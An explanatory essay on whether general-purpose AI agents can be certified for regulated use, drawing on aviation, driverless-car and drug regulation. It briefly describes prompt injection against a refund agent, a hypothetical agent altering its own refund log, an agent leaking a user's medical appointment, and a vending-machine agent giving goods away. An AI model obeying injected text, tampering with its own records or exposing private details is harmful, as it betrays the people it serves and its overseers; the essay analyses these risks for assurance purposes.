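# Certifying general-purpose AI agents for regulated use, and whether capability can be separated from guaranteed behaviour

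## What is a general-purpose agent, and what does it mean to certify one?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as databases, payment systems or email. A general-purpose agent can take on many kinds of task that its provider did not list in advance. Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. Authorities have long certified aircraft and medical devices, which have a stated use and a known configuration. Companies now want to use agents in hospitals, banks and public offices, but an agent may lack both a stated use and a known configuration.

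### The agent loop

Most current agents rely on a large language model, which takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot act on outside systems, such as a bank account, by itself. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how ordinary software turns the text into action in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

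An imaginary bank has an agent that reads customers' complaints and can refund fees. The agent has tools for looking up an account's transactions, reading the fee schedule, paying a refund and passing a case to an employee. A customer writes that the bank charged the same $35 overdraft fee twice. The model requests the transactions, which show two charges on one day, and then the fee schedule, which allows one. It requests a $35 refund, the payment system confirms it, and the model writes the reply.

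The bank has firm rules for this work. A refund may go only to the account that paid the fee, total refunds on a fee may never exceed the fee, and an employee must approve any refund above $50. The bank also has expectations that are harder to write down: the complaint should have merit, the reply should be true, and customers with equal claims should be treated equally. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds among the ordinary actions of customer-service agents, along with searching a knowledge base and retrieving a customer's order history.

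Nobody at the bank wrote out that sequence of steps beforehand. The model's output also varies from run to run, so the same complaint may lead to different steps tomorrow. For this reason, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends running the same tests many times. The complaint also enters the same prompt as the bank's instructions, so a customer could slip in a line ordering the agent to refund every fee of the past year, and the model might act on it. Engineers call it prompt injection when an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions.

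### The model and the system around it

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, its tools, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), uses "harness" more broadly to mean all the software that mediates between the model's output and its effects outside. Under either definition, the model is one part of what a bank would deploy.

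The parts of an agent other than the model change its results a good deal. Liu cites an early demonstration in which running GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its score on a set of coding tasks from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in one attempt. On WildClawBench, a more recent benchmark, the outcome can change even when the tasks and files stay the same and only the harness varies. Liu concludes that evaluators should assess the model and harness as a pair.

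The damage an agent can do also depends on its surroundings. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that one team may give a model read-only access to a database while another lets the same model write to it. Without the refund tool, the bank's agent could still mislead a customer, but it could not pay out money. We can therefore infer little about the deployed agent from a safety score for the model alone, and Nannini and colleagues read EU law as regulating the model and the agent built on it separately.

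The term "general-purpose" needs care because a general-purpose model can sit inside a very narrow agent. The refund agent's model could write poetry or debug code, but the agent has only a handful of tools and one job. IMDA separates two things that make an agent broader. One is its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. This may be a few predefined functions, or a whole computer and browser, where the agent can click and type wherever a person could. The other is autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An agent has little autonomy when it must follow a detailed procedure, and a lot when its instructions tell it to use its own judgement.

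OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people operate through chat applications, is broad in both respects. It compiles research, answers customer enquiries and debugs code. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy it in its default configuration in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. There is no sharp line between OpenClaw and the refund agent. If the bank let its agent also answer mortgage questions, then open accounts, then use a browser, it would end up with a general-purpose agent without changing the model.

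### What an assessor needs

An assessor begins with the intended purpose, the use for which the provider offers the system. For the bank, this might be "refunding account fees to retail customers who complain in writing". The requirements follow from this purpose and must be specific enough that someone could show the system had broken them. "No refund exceeds the fee" is specific enough, whereas "the agent behaves responsibly" is too vague.

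The next step is a hazard analysis, which covers what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. IMDA's factors for severity include access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions; those for likelihood include autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. As an example, its framework describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

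The assessor then needs evidence and an argument that connects it to the requirements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that evidence without claims is unfocused testing, and that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them give only the appearance of assurance. A safety case is a written argument of this kind, together with its evidence, for a stated use in a stated setting.

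All of this applies to a fixed configuration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other machines that act physically, ties every claim of trustworthiness to one system configuration, one range of tasks and one environment, and cautions against reusing evidence after a material change. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes a certificate that binds one version of an agent to the evidence for that version. The certificate covers an "operational envelope" that includes the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must hold in every run and the regulatory rules that limit its decisions. Keeping a configuration fixed is harder for an agent than for most software. Bolin notes, for example, that outside servers that supply tools to Codex can change the list of tools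 mid-conversation.

The last item is a procedure for handling changes to the configuration. IMDA suggests a review whenever the model, tools or business context changes or performance drops, with a light review for a reworded prompt and a full one for a new model. Medical regulators have a more formal procedure, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes modifications in advance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) names it as part of the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software that learns.

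### Forms of approval

People use "certification" for several legally different acts.

- Regulatory clearance is an authority's decision, after reviewing evidence, that a company may market a product for a stated use; much medical software needs it.
- In a conformity assessment the provider, or for some products an accredited outside body, checks the product against legal requirements before sale, a method which, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain, the EU's AI Act took over from product safety law.
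- Supervision examines a firm, including how it controls the models it uses, and usually involves no approval of each model.
- A professional licence allows a person, such as a doctor, to practise, and the licensing body can take it away.
- A private certificate is a company's or auditor's statement that a product meets a published standard, and its weight depends on who chooses to rely on it.

The refund agent would most likely face supervision first, when examiners ask the bank how it controls the agent. Examiners in the United States would have little agent-specific guidance. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), the banking agencies replaced their long-standing guidance on models on 17 April 2026 with a text that excludes generative and agentic AI. It is also unsettled who would issue certificates for agents if a market for them developed. *Delegation Rights*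 (2026) considers the online platforms on which agents act, governments, and independent auditors under public oversight, but its economic model does not specify which.

### Four strengths of evidence

Assurance means evidence and argument that give good reason to be confident harmful failures stay below a stated rate. A guarantee is a claim that holds in every case its assumptions cover. Evidence can support such claims at four quite different levels of strength.

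The strongest is proof, which establishes that a property holds in every case the assumptions allow, including cases nobody has thought of. For the bank, a proof might establish that the refunds on a fee never add up to more than the fee, whatever text the model produces. This guarantee depends on the assumptions being true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) directs reviewers to ask whether the verified mathematical description corresponds to the software that actually runs. A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down. If the bank forgot to require that the money go to the right account, the proof about totals would still be valid even if a customer's refund went to a stranger.

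A probability bound is weaker. It usually states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of failure on a new case is at most ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the bank could claim with 95% confidence that its agent pays baseless complaints in no more than one in a thousand cases. The 95% refers to the method, which would produce a false bound at most 5% of the time if it were repeated on fresh samples. The claim also depends on new complaints resembling those in the sample, which they would no longer do once customers discovered wording that reliably produces a refund.

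Without such a sampling argument, test results cover only the cases tried. If the agent handled 980 of 1,000 invented complaints correctly, the bank knows about those 1,000 complaints and can make an informed guess about others. The remaining 20 may also include a rare and expensive failure that an average would not show. Tests are nonetheless good at finding faults. IMDA reports that when Google and Singaporean agencies tried a computer-using agent on applications for social assistance, the agent put irrelevant personal details into the forms in a significant number of cases, and that the logs of its reasoning helped to show why.

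The weakest is evidence of a careful process, in which qualified people review the design, someone with authority accepts the remaining risk, and the firm keeps incident records. Such a process makes faults more likely to come to light, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the conditions a guarantee depends on. Only a mathematical proof fully discharges a condition. Data, an authorised decision or an engineering review can satisfy it "with stated evidence", and the record should show which was used. The ranking reflects how much each kind of evidence establishes about its own claim, not how important the claim is. A bank may learn more from a mediocre test of whether its agent treats customers fairly than from a proof that every refund is a positive number. Different kinds of evidence can also be combined. Where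 full certification is not achievable, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) suggests probability bounds, certification of single components, or guarantees that hold only within specified operating conditions.

### The two positions

Many lawyers and engineers doubt that a general-purpose agent can supply what an assessor needs. If the provider cannot list the tasks, it cannot write complete requirements or analyse all the hazards, and its tests sample from a range of uses that nobody has described. New models, tools, memory or surroundings may also change the agent's behaviour after the assessment, which is called behavioural drift. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that agents strain both assumptions. They open with Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which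 Claude ran an office vending machine and sold metal cubes below cost. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved greatly with later models and better oversight, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same set-up lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot at present meet the Act's essential requirements. Anthropic itself writes that its layered defences against prompt injection, even together, are "not a guarantee".

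The opposing camp can accept all of this about the model and still reject the conclusion, because it holds that nobody needs to trust a model that only proposes actions while separate, simpler software decides whether they happen. This is architectural separation, and the software that does the checking is the enforcement layer. Safin and Balta describe one version, "tool fencing", in which the tool itself refuses any call outside set limits, regardless of how the model came to make it. The bank's refund tool would look up the fee, compare the account numbers and hold back anything above $50. IMDA describes a working system of this kind at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Its payroll agent never sees salaries or bank details, and every action the agent takes passes through protected hardware that blocks anything the human resources director has not authorised for that month.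 Practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) favour similar divisions, such as a conventional data layer with a language model on top to interpret it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calls for three separately certified stages, each with a failure probability that auditors can estimate independently, so that the bounds for each stage combine into a bound for the whole system.

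The two camps can agree about the $50 limit and still disagree about how many of the bank's other concerns software can check in the same way, and about how general the agent remains once those checks are in place. They also differ on a technical question that *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* lists as open, which is under what conditions guarantees about individual components extend to the behaviour of the complete system.

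## Do regulated industries require proof?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that deep learning cannot provide the "rigorous guarantees that traditional regulatory frameworks require". Many sceptics about certifying agents likewise assume that regulators of dangerous products insist on knowing in advance how a product will behave. The rules for aircraft, driverless cars, medicines and crash safety only partly support this assumption.

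### Aircraft software

Aviation has the strictest target. A catastrophic failure condition would prevent an aeroplane from flying on and landing safely. It must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the limit at about one such failure per billion flight hours, because a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each. No manufacturer could show this by test flying, since a billion hours is about 115,000 years, so regulators look closely at how the manufacturer designed and built the system.

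The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. The developer works out the worst effect a fault in a piece of software could have on the aircraft, which determines the software's level. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer must meet and the more thoroughly its tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
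|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, the tests must run every line of this code at least once. At level B, they must also include a case in which the software allows reverse thrust and one in which it blocks it. At level A, they must also show that each condition affects the outcome independently, by changing only the wheel signal in one comparison and only the lever in another.

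Most of the other objectives concern process. The developer plans the work, reviews it, controls versions and keeps records, and for more critical software, someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. The work should also be traceable, so that an auditor can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a piece of code and find out why it is there.

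A developer can satisfy DO-178C without proving anything mathematically. Tests may exercise every condition in a program and still miss a combination of altitude and speed at which a calculation overflows. A supplement, DO-333, allows but does not require developers to use formal methods, including mathematical proof, in place of some reviews and tests. DO-178C also does not assign a failure rate to software that meets a given level. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate level C with one failure in a million and level D with one in a thousand, but call such allocations speculative.

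So the industry with the most demanding target relies heavily on records of careful work, which don't establish a failure rate by themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is reasonable because engineers who examine a design thoroughly can become confident that it has few or no faults, and a system with few faults will seldom fail. A feasible amount of testing adds to that confidence. At first, it need only be enough to justify flying a small fleet for a year or so, and each year of safe flying adds confidence for the next. The first passengers bear a somewhat higher estimated risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby still consider tolerable.

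The argument depends on near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They also expect assurance to rely more on analysis of the program itself, including formal methods, as the consequences of failure become more serious. Proof may be optional in DO-178C, but a developer who can neither prove nor explain what the software does has very little evidence to offer for certification at level A.

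The Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future civil aircraft certification in the United States, include another test that would be difficult for a general-purpose model. The property called "innocuity" requires the developer to show that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable impact. The usual example is a software library installed for only a few of its functions. In the bank's refund agent, the surplus would be nearly everything the model can do, including writing poetry and debugging code.

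The manufacturer and airlines must also report incidents after approval. Investigators look for the cause, and the US Federal Aviation Administration orders corrections or, in extreme cases, grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby count the failures of that aircraft's MCAS flight-control software among accidents caused largely by unexpected interactions between parts, which proofs about the separate parts could miss.

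### Machine learning in the cockpit

A neural network does not fit the chain from requirement to code, because its behaviour comes from training on examples. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It does not rule out machine learning, but it wants evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", together with robustness tests, controls on the training data, a controlled configuration and monitoring in service. EASA also insists that AI must not lower the level of safety people expect from aviation.

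Most of this is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA published a first set of proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* explains that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

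Guidance for more autonomous systems is less developed. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its guidance that for the first time explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or absent during the operation. It also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Language models were a research topic at EASA's September conference in Cologne. One finalist in a competition there was a cockpit assistant that organises information and compares options for the crew. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

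The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a US government meeting, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publishing the standard. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, now due on 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027. The page says that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", and that the committee's task is to find "common sense approaches" to certifying them.

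Manufacturers do not have to wait for the final texts, because EASA can start cautiously, one project at a time. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) records that the agency had already applied its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product with features that existing rules do not cover.

EASA's September paper also covers when software tools need qualification, which bears directly on architectural separation. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This is close to the argument for an enforcement layer, but full verification is a demanding requirement. The bank's software can fully verify that a refund goes to the right account,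 but it has no comparable way to verify that the complaint was genuine.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars on public roads already contain opaque components, since they depend on machine learning to perceive other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even a separate safety monitor for such a car would probably need machine learning to detect traffic. A regulator that rejected all opaque components would therefore have to reject driverless cars.

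On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The rules consist of two parallel texts, each under an older international agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under the first agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, according to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The second agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

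The manufacturer first defines the car's operating domain, which is the only set of conditions in which the system may be active. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* mentions road type, speed, weather and geographic zone. The manufacturer must then show that the system is at least as safe within this domain as a competent and careful human driver.

It does so with a safety case, which must cover the whole task of driving. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the full life of the product, and that any virtual test environment must meet credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft had no single performance metric. According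 to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case, and on how they interpret "competent and careful". US roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a fleet would have to drive an enormous distance before its record could confirm that it was even as safe as human drivers. Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the current number of road deaths. They suggest a realistic target might be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is about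 as strict as commercial aviation or stricter, and far above the UN threshold.

The rules strongly emphasise what happens after launch. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Cruise's experience running driverless taxis in San Francisco suggests why. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise taxi, which dragged them for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed.

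Individual states still have to approve cars under the adopted rules, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United States joined only the agreement without mutual recognition, and its road safety agency, NHTSA, was still circulating an outline of possible topics in October, including the safety case and remote assistance. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. Meanwhile, the number of private robotaxis in China and the United States more than doubled to 8,000 in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in the AFP report.

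### Medicines and crash tests

Regulators approve medicines largely on statistical evidence. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, so that the two groups are alike on average, and then compare the results. If the difference is larger than chance is likely to produce, the drug is the likely cause. The regulator approves the drug for a named condition at a stated dose, knowing that it will not help some patients and will harm a few. A trial of several thousand people will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so the company must keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

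Crash safety also relies on standardised tests. US rules specify a crash at 35 miles per hour, with dummies in the seats. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests samples and can order recalls.

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that both regimes work but argue that the same methods cannot work for deep learning. They say a test is informative when a causal theory connects it to later use. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 miles per hour should also protect them at 20. Body weight affects how a drug acts, so results from patients of one weight apply to future patients of similar weight. No one has such a theory for neural networks. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with safe and dangerous requests, where every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing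 every request that contains that word, and then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without saying "help".

This explains well why a high benchmark score may give a regulator little information about requests of a different kind, but it seems too strict as an account of what regulators require. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a settled theory of how they work. Even when a theory exists, it can mislead. Early airbags, designed to protect adults in severe crashes, killed some children and small adults in slow collisions they would otherwise have survived. Regulators responded by changing the tests. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, and claim only that regulation rests on the best causal theory of its time.

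A random sample can also support a conclusion about the population it came from without any theory of the mechanism, but it cannot support one about a different population. This is less of a problem for drug regulators, because human bodies do not change in response to an approval, whereas a bank's customers may reword their complaints once they learn what works.

### What the regimes have in common

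None of these regimes requires proof of how a product will behave in every case. They require a claim narrow enough to check, such as the effect of one drug on one condition, or the safety of a car on certain roads in certain weather. The product on sale must also match the one assessed. A drug company cannot quietly alter the formula, and an aircraft manufacturer that changes certified software has to assess the change. After approval, someone must watch for failures, with the power to correct them or withdraw the product.

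The regimes differ most in how they treat opacity and variability. Drug regulators accept both, since a drug's mechanism may be obscure and its effects vary between patients. The new driverless rules allow opaque perception systems inside a vehicle that authorities judge as a whole. Crash safety rules allow for some variation between cars and collisions, but engineers understand the physics well. Aviation rules are the least tolerant. The established software standard does not readily accommodate trained networks, and the draft rules start with systems that support or cooperate with people.

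Opacity and variable output are therefore not enough to disqualify an agent. The size of the harm also matters. A mistaken $35 refund does far less harm than a plane crash, so a bank could reasonably seek approval for its refund agent with a failure rate that no aircraft manufacturer would consider. A general-purpose agent has more trouble with the narrow claim and the fixed configuration. EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant, among other things, what the boundaries of the system's operational domain are and what it should not be used for. The bank can answer both questions for an agent that only refunds fees, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to answer either, because the assistant will attempt whatever its users type and they can add tools later.

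## Why is a general-purpose agent hard to specify?

The bank can say what its refund agent should not be used for because it knows what the agent is for. Engineers need the same knowledge to verify a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual terms. A specification defines how the system should behave, validation checks whether people need it to behave that way, and verification checks whether the finished system does so. Verification therefore needs a specification to compare behaviour with. If an agent pays out $35 in a test, engineers can't judge the result until someone has said whether it should have paid.

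The most important safety requirements come from a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a loop in which engineers look for ways the system could lead to harm, change the design to remove or reduce each one, and then look again, since a fix can introduce new hazards. In HAZOP, an established method, engineers ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking questions such as what would happen if the output "is a lie" or "is biased".

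The answers to these questions about an output depend on the task, what the agent's tools can affect, and the setting, including who else is involved. For example, a late reply is a nuisance in a fee dispute but may be fatal in an emergency call. A general-purpose agent leaves the task, the tools' effects and the setting open. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function, but for a general-purpose system they would have to consider every function someone might ask of it and every environment it might end up in.

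This is also a problem for people who would rather put checks around the model than verify it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such checks but point out that the checks depend on well-defined requirements, because software cannot catch an error that nobody has defined.

### From refunds to open-ended work

With its four tools, the refund agent could break the bank's rules, for example by paying the wrong account, or fall short of its expectations, for example by accepting a baseless complaint. It could also reject a valid complaint, disclose another customer's transactions, or refer so many cases that employees start approving them without reading them. The bank's staff might think of a few other hazards, but every hazard will involve an account, a fee, a reply or a referral, because the agent cannot affect anything else.

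Even a narrow agent can have a long list of requirements. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated hazard analysis of an assistant for medical records, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them overlapping. When a language model merged similar ones in a random sample of 205, 77 remained. A hospital could work through a list like that because it concerns one assistant with a known set of tools.

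Now suppose the bank gives its agent three more tools.

| New tool | What the agent can now do | Some new hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Send any text to anyone | Sends a customer's transactions to an ex-husband; promises a loan the bank never offered |
| Web browser | Read any page and fill in any form | Obeys instructions hidden in a page; accepts a contract for the bank |
| Code execution | Run any program its permissions allow | Deletes records; alters the log of its own refunds |

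With the original four tools, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five calls, and software could check them all. But a single browser call can take any action on any website, and a code call can run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, even whether it will stop.

Tools that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can only list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. With no attacker involved and every tool working properly, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleague, giving the appointment as the reason.

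Doshi and colleagues find such hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries. They list the people affected, what each of them values, the losses if the agent failed to respect those values, and the behaviour that could cause each loss. They derive a requirement from the user's interest in privacy that notification emails contain only essential details. They then turn this requirement into a rule that software can check, which forbids emails from revealing an event's details to anyone who is not attending unless the user agrees.

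The rule works because a calendar records who is attending. A general-purpose agent could handle the same appointment while filing an insurance claim, writing to a doctor or planning a holiday, and different people would be entitled to know about it each time. The broad losses to prevent, such as lost money, injury or exposed secrets, are few for any agent. But turning "do not expose secrets" into a rule software can check requires details of the task, and every new kind of task needs its own, so the list of rules has no practical end. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about general-purpose robots, which have too many possible behaviours to list or test exhaustively. This problem may also be why Hong and colleagues found no checkable rules for the agent as a whole in any of 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents.

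Some of the difficulty may come from lack of effort. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes of harm in the most advanced AI systems that less structured analysis may miss, and that the companies building these systems did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. More of this work would certainly help, but finding more hazards does not by itself give reviewers good reason to think that no serious ones are missing. Hazard analysis is inexact even for conventional machines. Still, the refund agent can affect only a few things, so reviewers have some grounds for thinking they have covered the important cases.

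A provider could instead try to state which tasks its agent does well. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has no accepted way to define this range, so researchers use "generalizable" for quite different sets of tasks. The paper proposes placing each agent in a hierarchy of tasks, for example web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking, and imagines a guarantee that an agent can complete bookings on at least 80% of airline websites. This would make claims easier to compare, but it would not specify what the agent does on the remaining websites, where it might stop harmlessly or buy the wrong ticket. A provider that sold its agent only for the listed tasks would also no longer be offering a general-purpose agent.

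### What changes after the assessment

Even if the list of requirements were complete, the agent could still change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a US Food and Drug Administration discussion paper that names many of the parts that can change, including the model, prompts, document retrieval and guardrails. A model supplier may also issue an update that the device's manufacturer did not ask for. Some of these changes have legal as well as technical consequences.

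An agent with memory can change without anyone updating it. If the refund agent stores a note that employees usually approve a certain customer's requests, it may investigate the next request less carefully. Casper and colleagues warn that an agent which retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when approved. They cite work from Shanghai AI Lab in which specific experiences weakened an agent's safety training.

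*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that practises with simulated money. The model, the account credentials and the owner stay the same, but practice changes the agent's memory, the logic that routes its work, and a learned skill for placing orders. The new version may well be better, but the evidence about how reliably the old version placed orders doesn't cover it. The owner might therefore let it continue with analysis and simulation but require human approval for live trades until someone evaluates it again.

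An agent's environment also changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists redesigned screens, new permission prompts, changed tool interfaces and reordered steps. An employee would probably cope if two buttons on a payment page swapped places, but an agent that had learned the old layout might press the wrong one.

A change need not invalidate everything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends linking each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes first mapping everything an agent depends on, then setting minimum conditions for its use and checking them on a schedule and after relevant changes. At the bank, a new fee schedule would mean repeating the tests of refund limits but not the tests of account matching. A new model would mean repeating nearly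 all the tests.

This works when the bank has a list of claims to go back to. If customers use a general-purpose agent for thousands of unrecorded purposes, an update that improves its coding may make it worse at reading tenancy agreements, and the provider would have no reason to test for that. *Toward Continuous Assurance* therefore does not aim to prove that open-ended agents are fully correct.

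### Randomness and open-endedness

The refund agent may also handle the same complaint differently on two runs when nothing about it has changed. At each step, a language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a refund dispute, simplified so that the next token selects one of four actions. The probability of action i is

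p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of that action and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance matters. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20% of the time, asks a question 14% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the first figure rises to 87%. At zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest score, so the agent should look up the order every time.

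In practice, outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large open model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

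The researchers traced the variation to the way servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can produce a slightly different total, which may change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

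In a speed test on a smaller model, their method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggested in January that such slowdowns might explain why companies used deterministic output mostly for debugging and verification. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had a method that kept the output deterministic and processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the earlier approach. A bank that runs its own model can therefore remove most of this randomness if it accepts slower processing. It cannot keep everything outside the model constant, though, and Hydari and Iqbal note that live databases, web pages and time-outs can still change what an agent does.

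A deterministic agent can also repeat its mistakes. If the model misreads the fee schedule, the agent will make the same error every time it receives that complaint, and customers who learn which wording works can reuse it. Determinism helps engineers reproduce a failure exactly and confirm that they have fixed it. But they learn little from it about how the agent will handle the next complaint, which will be worded differently.

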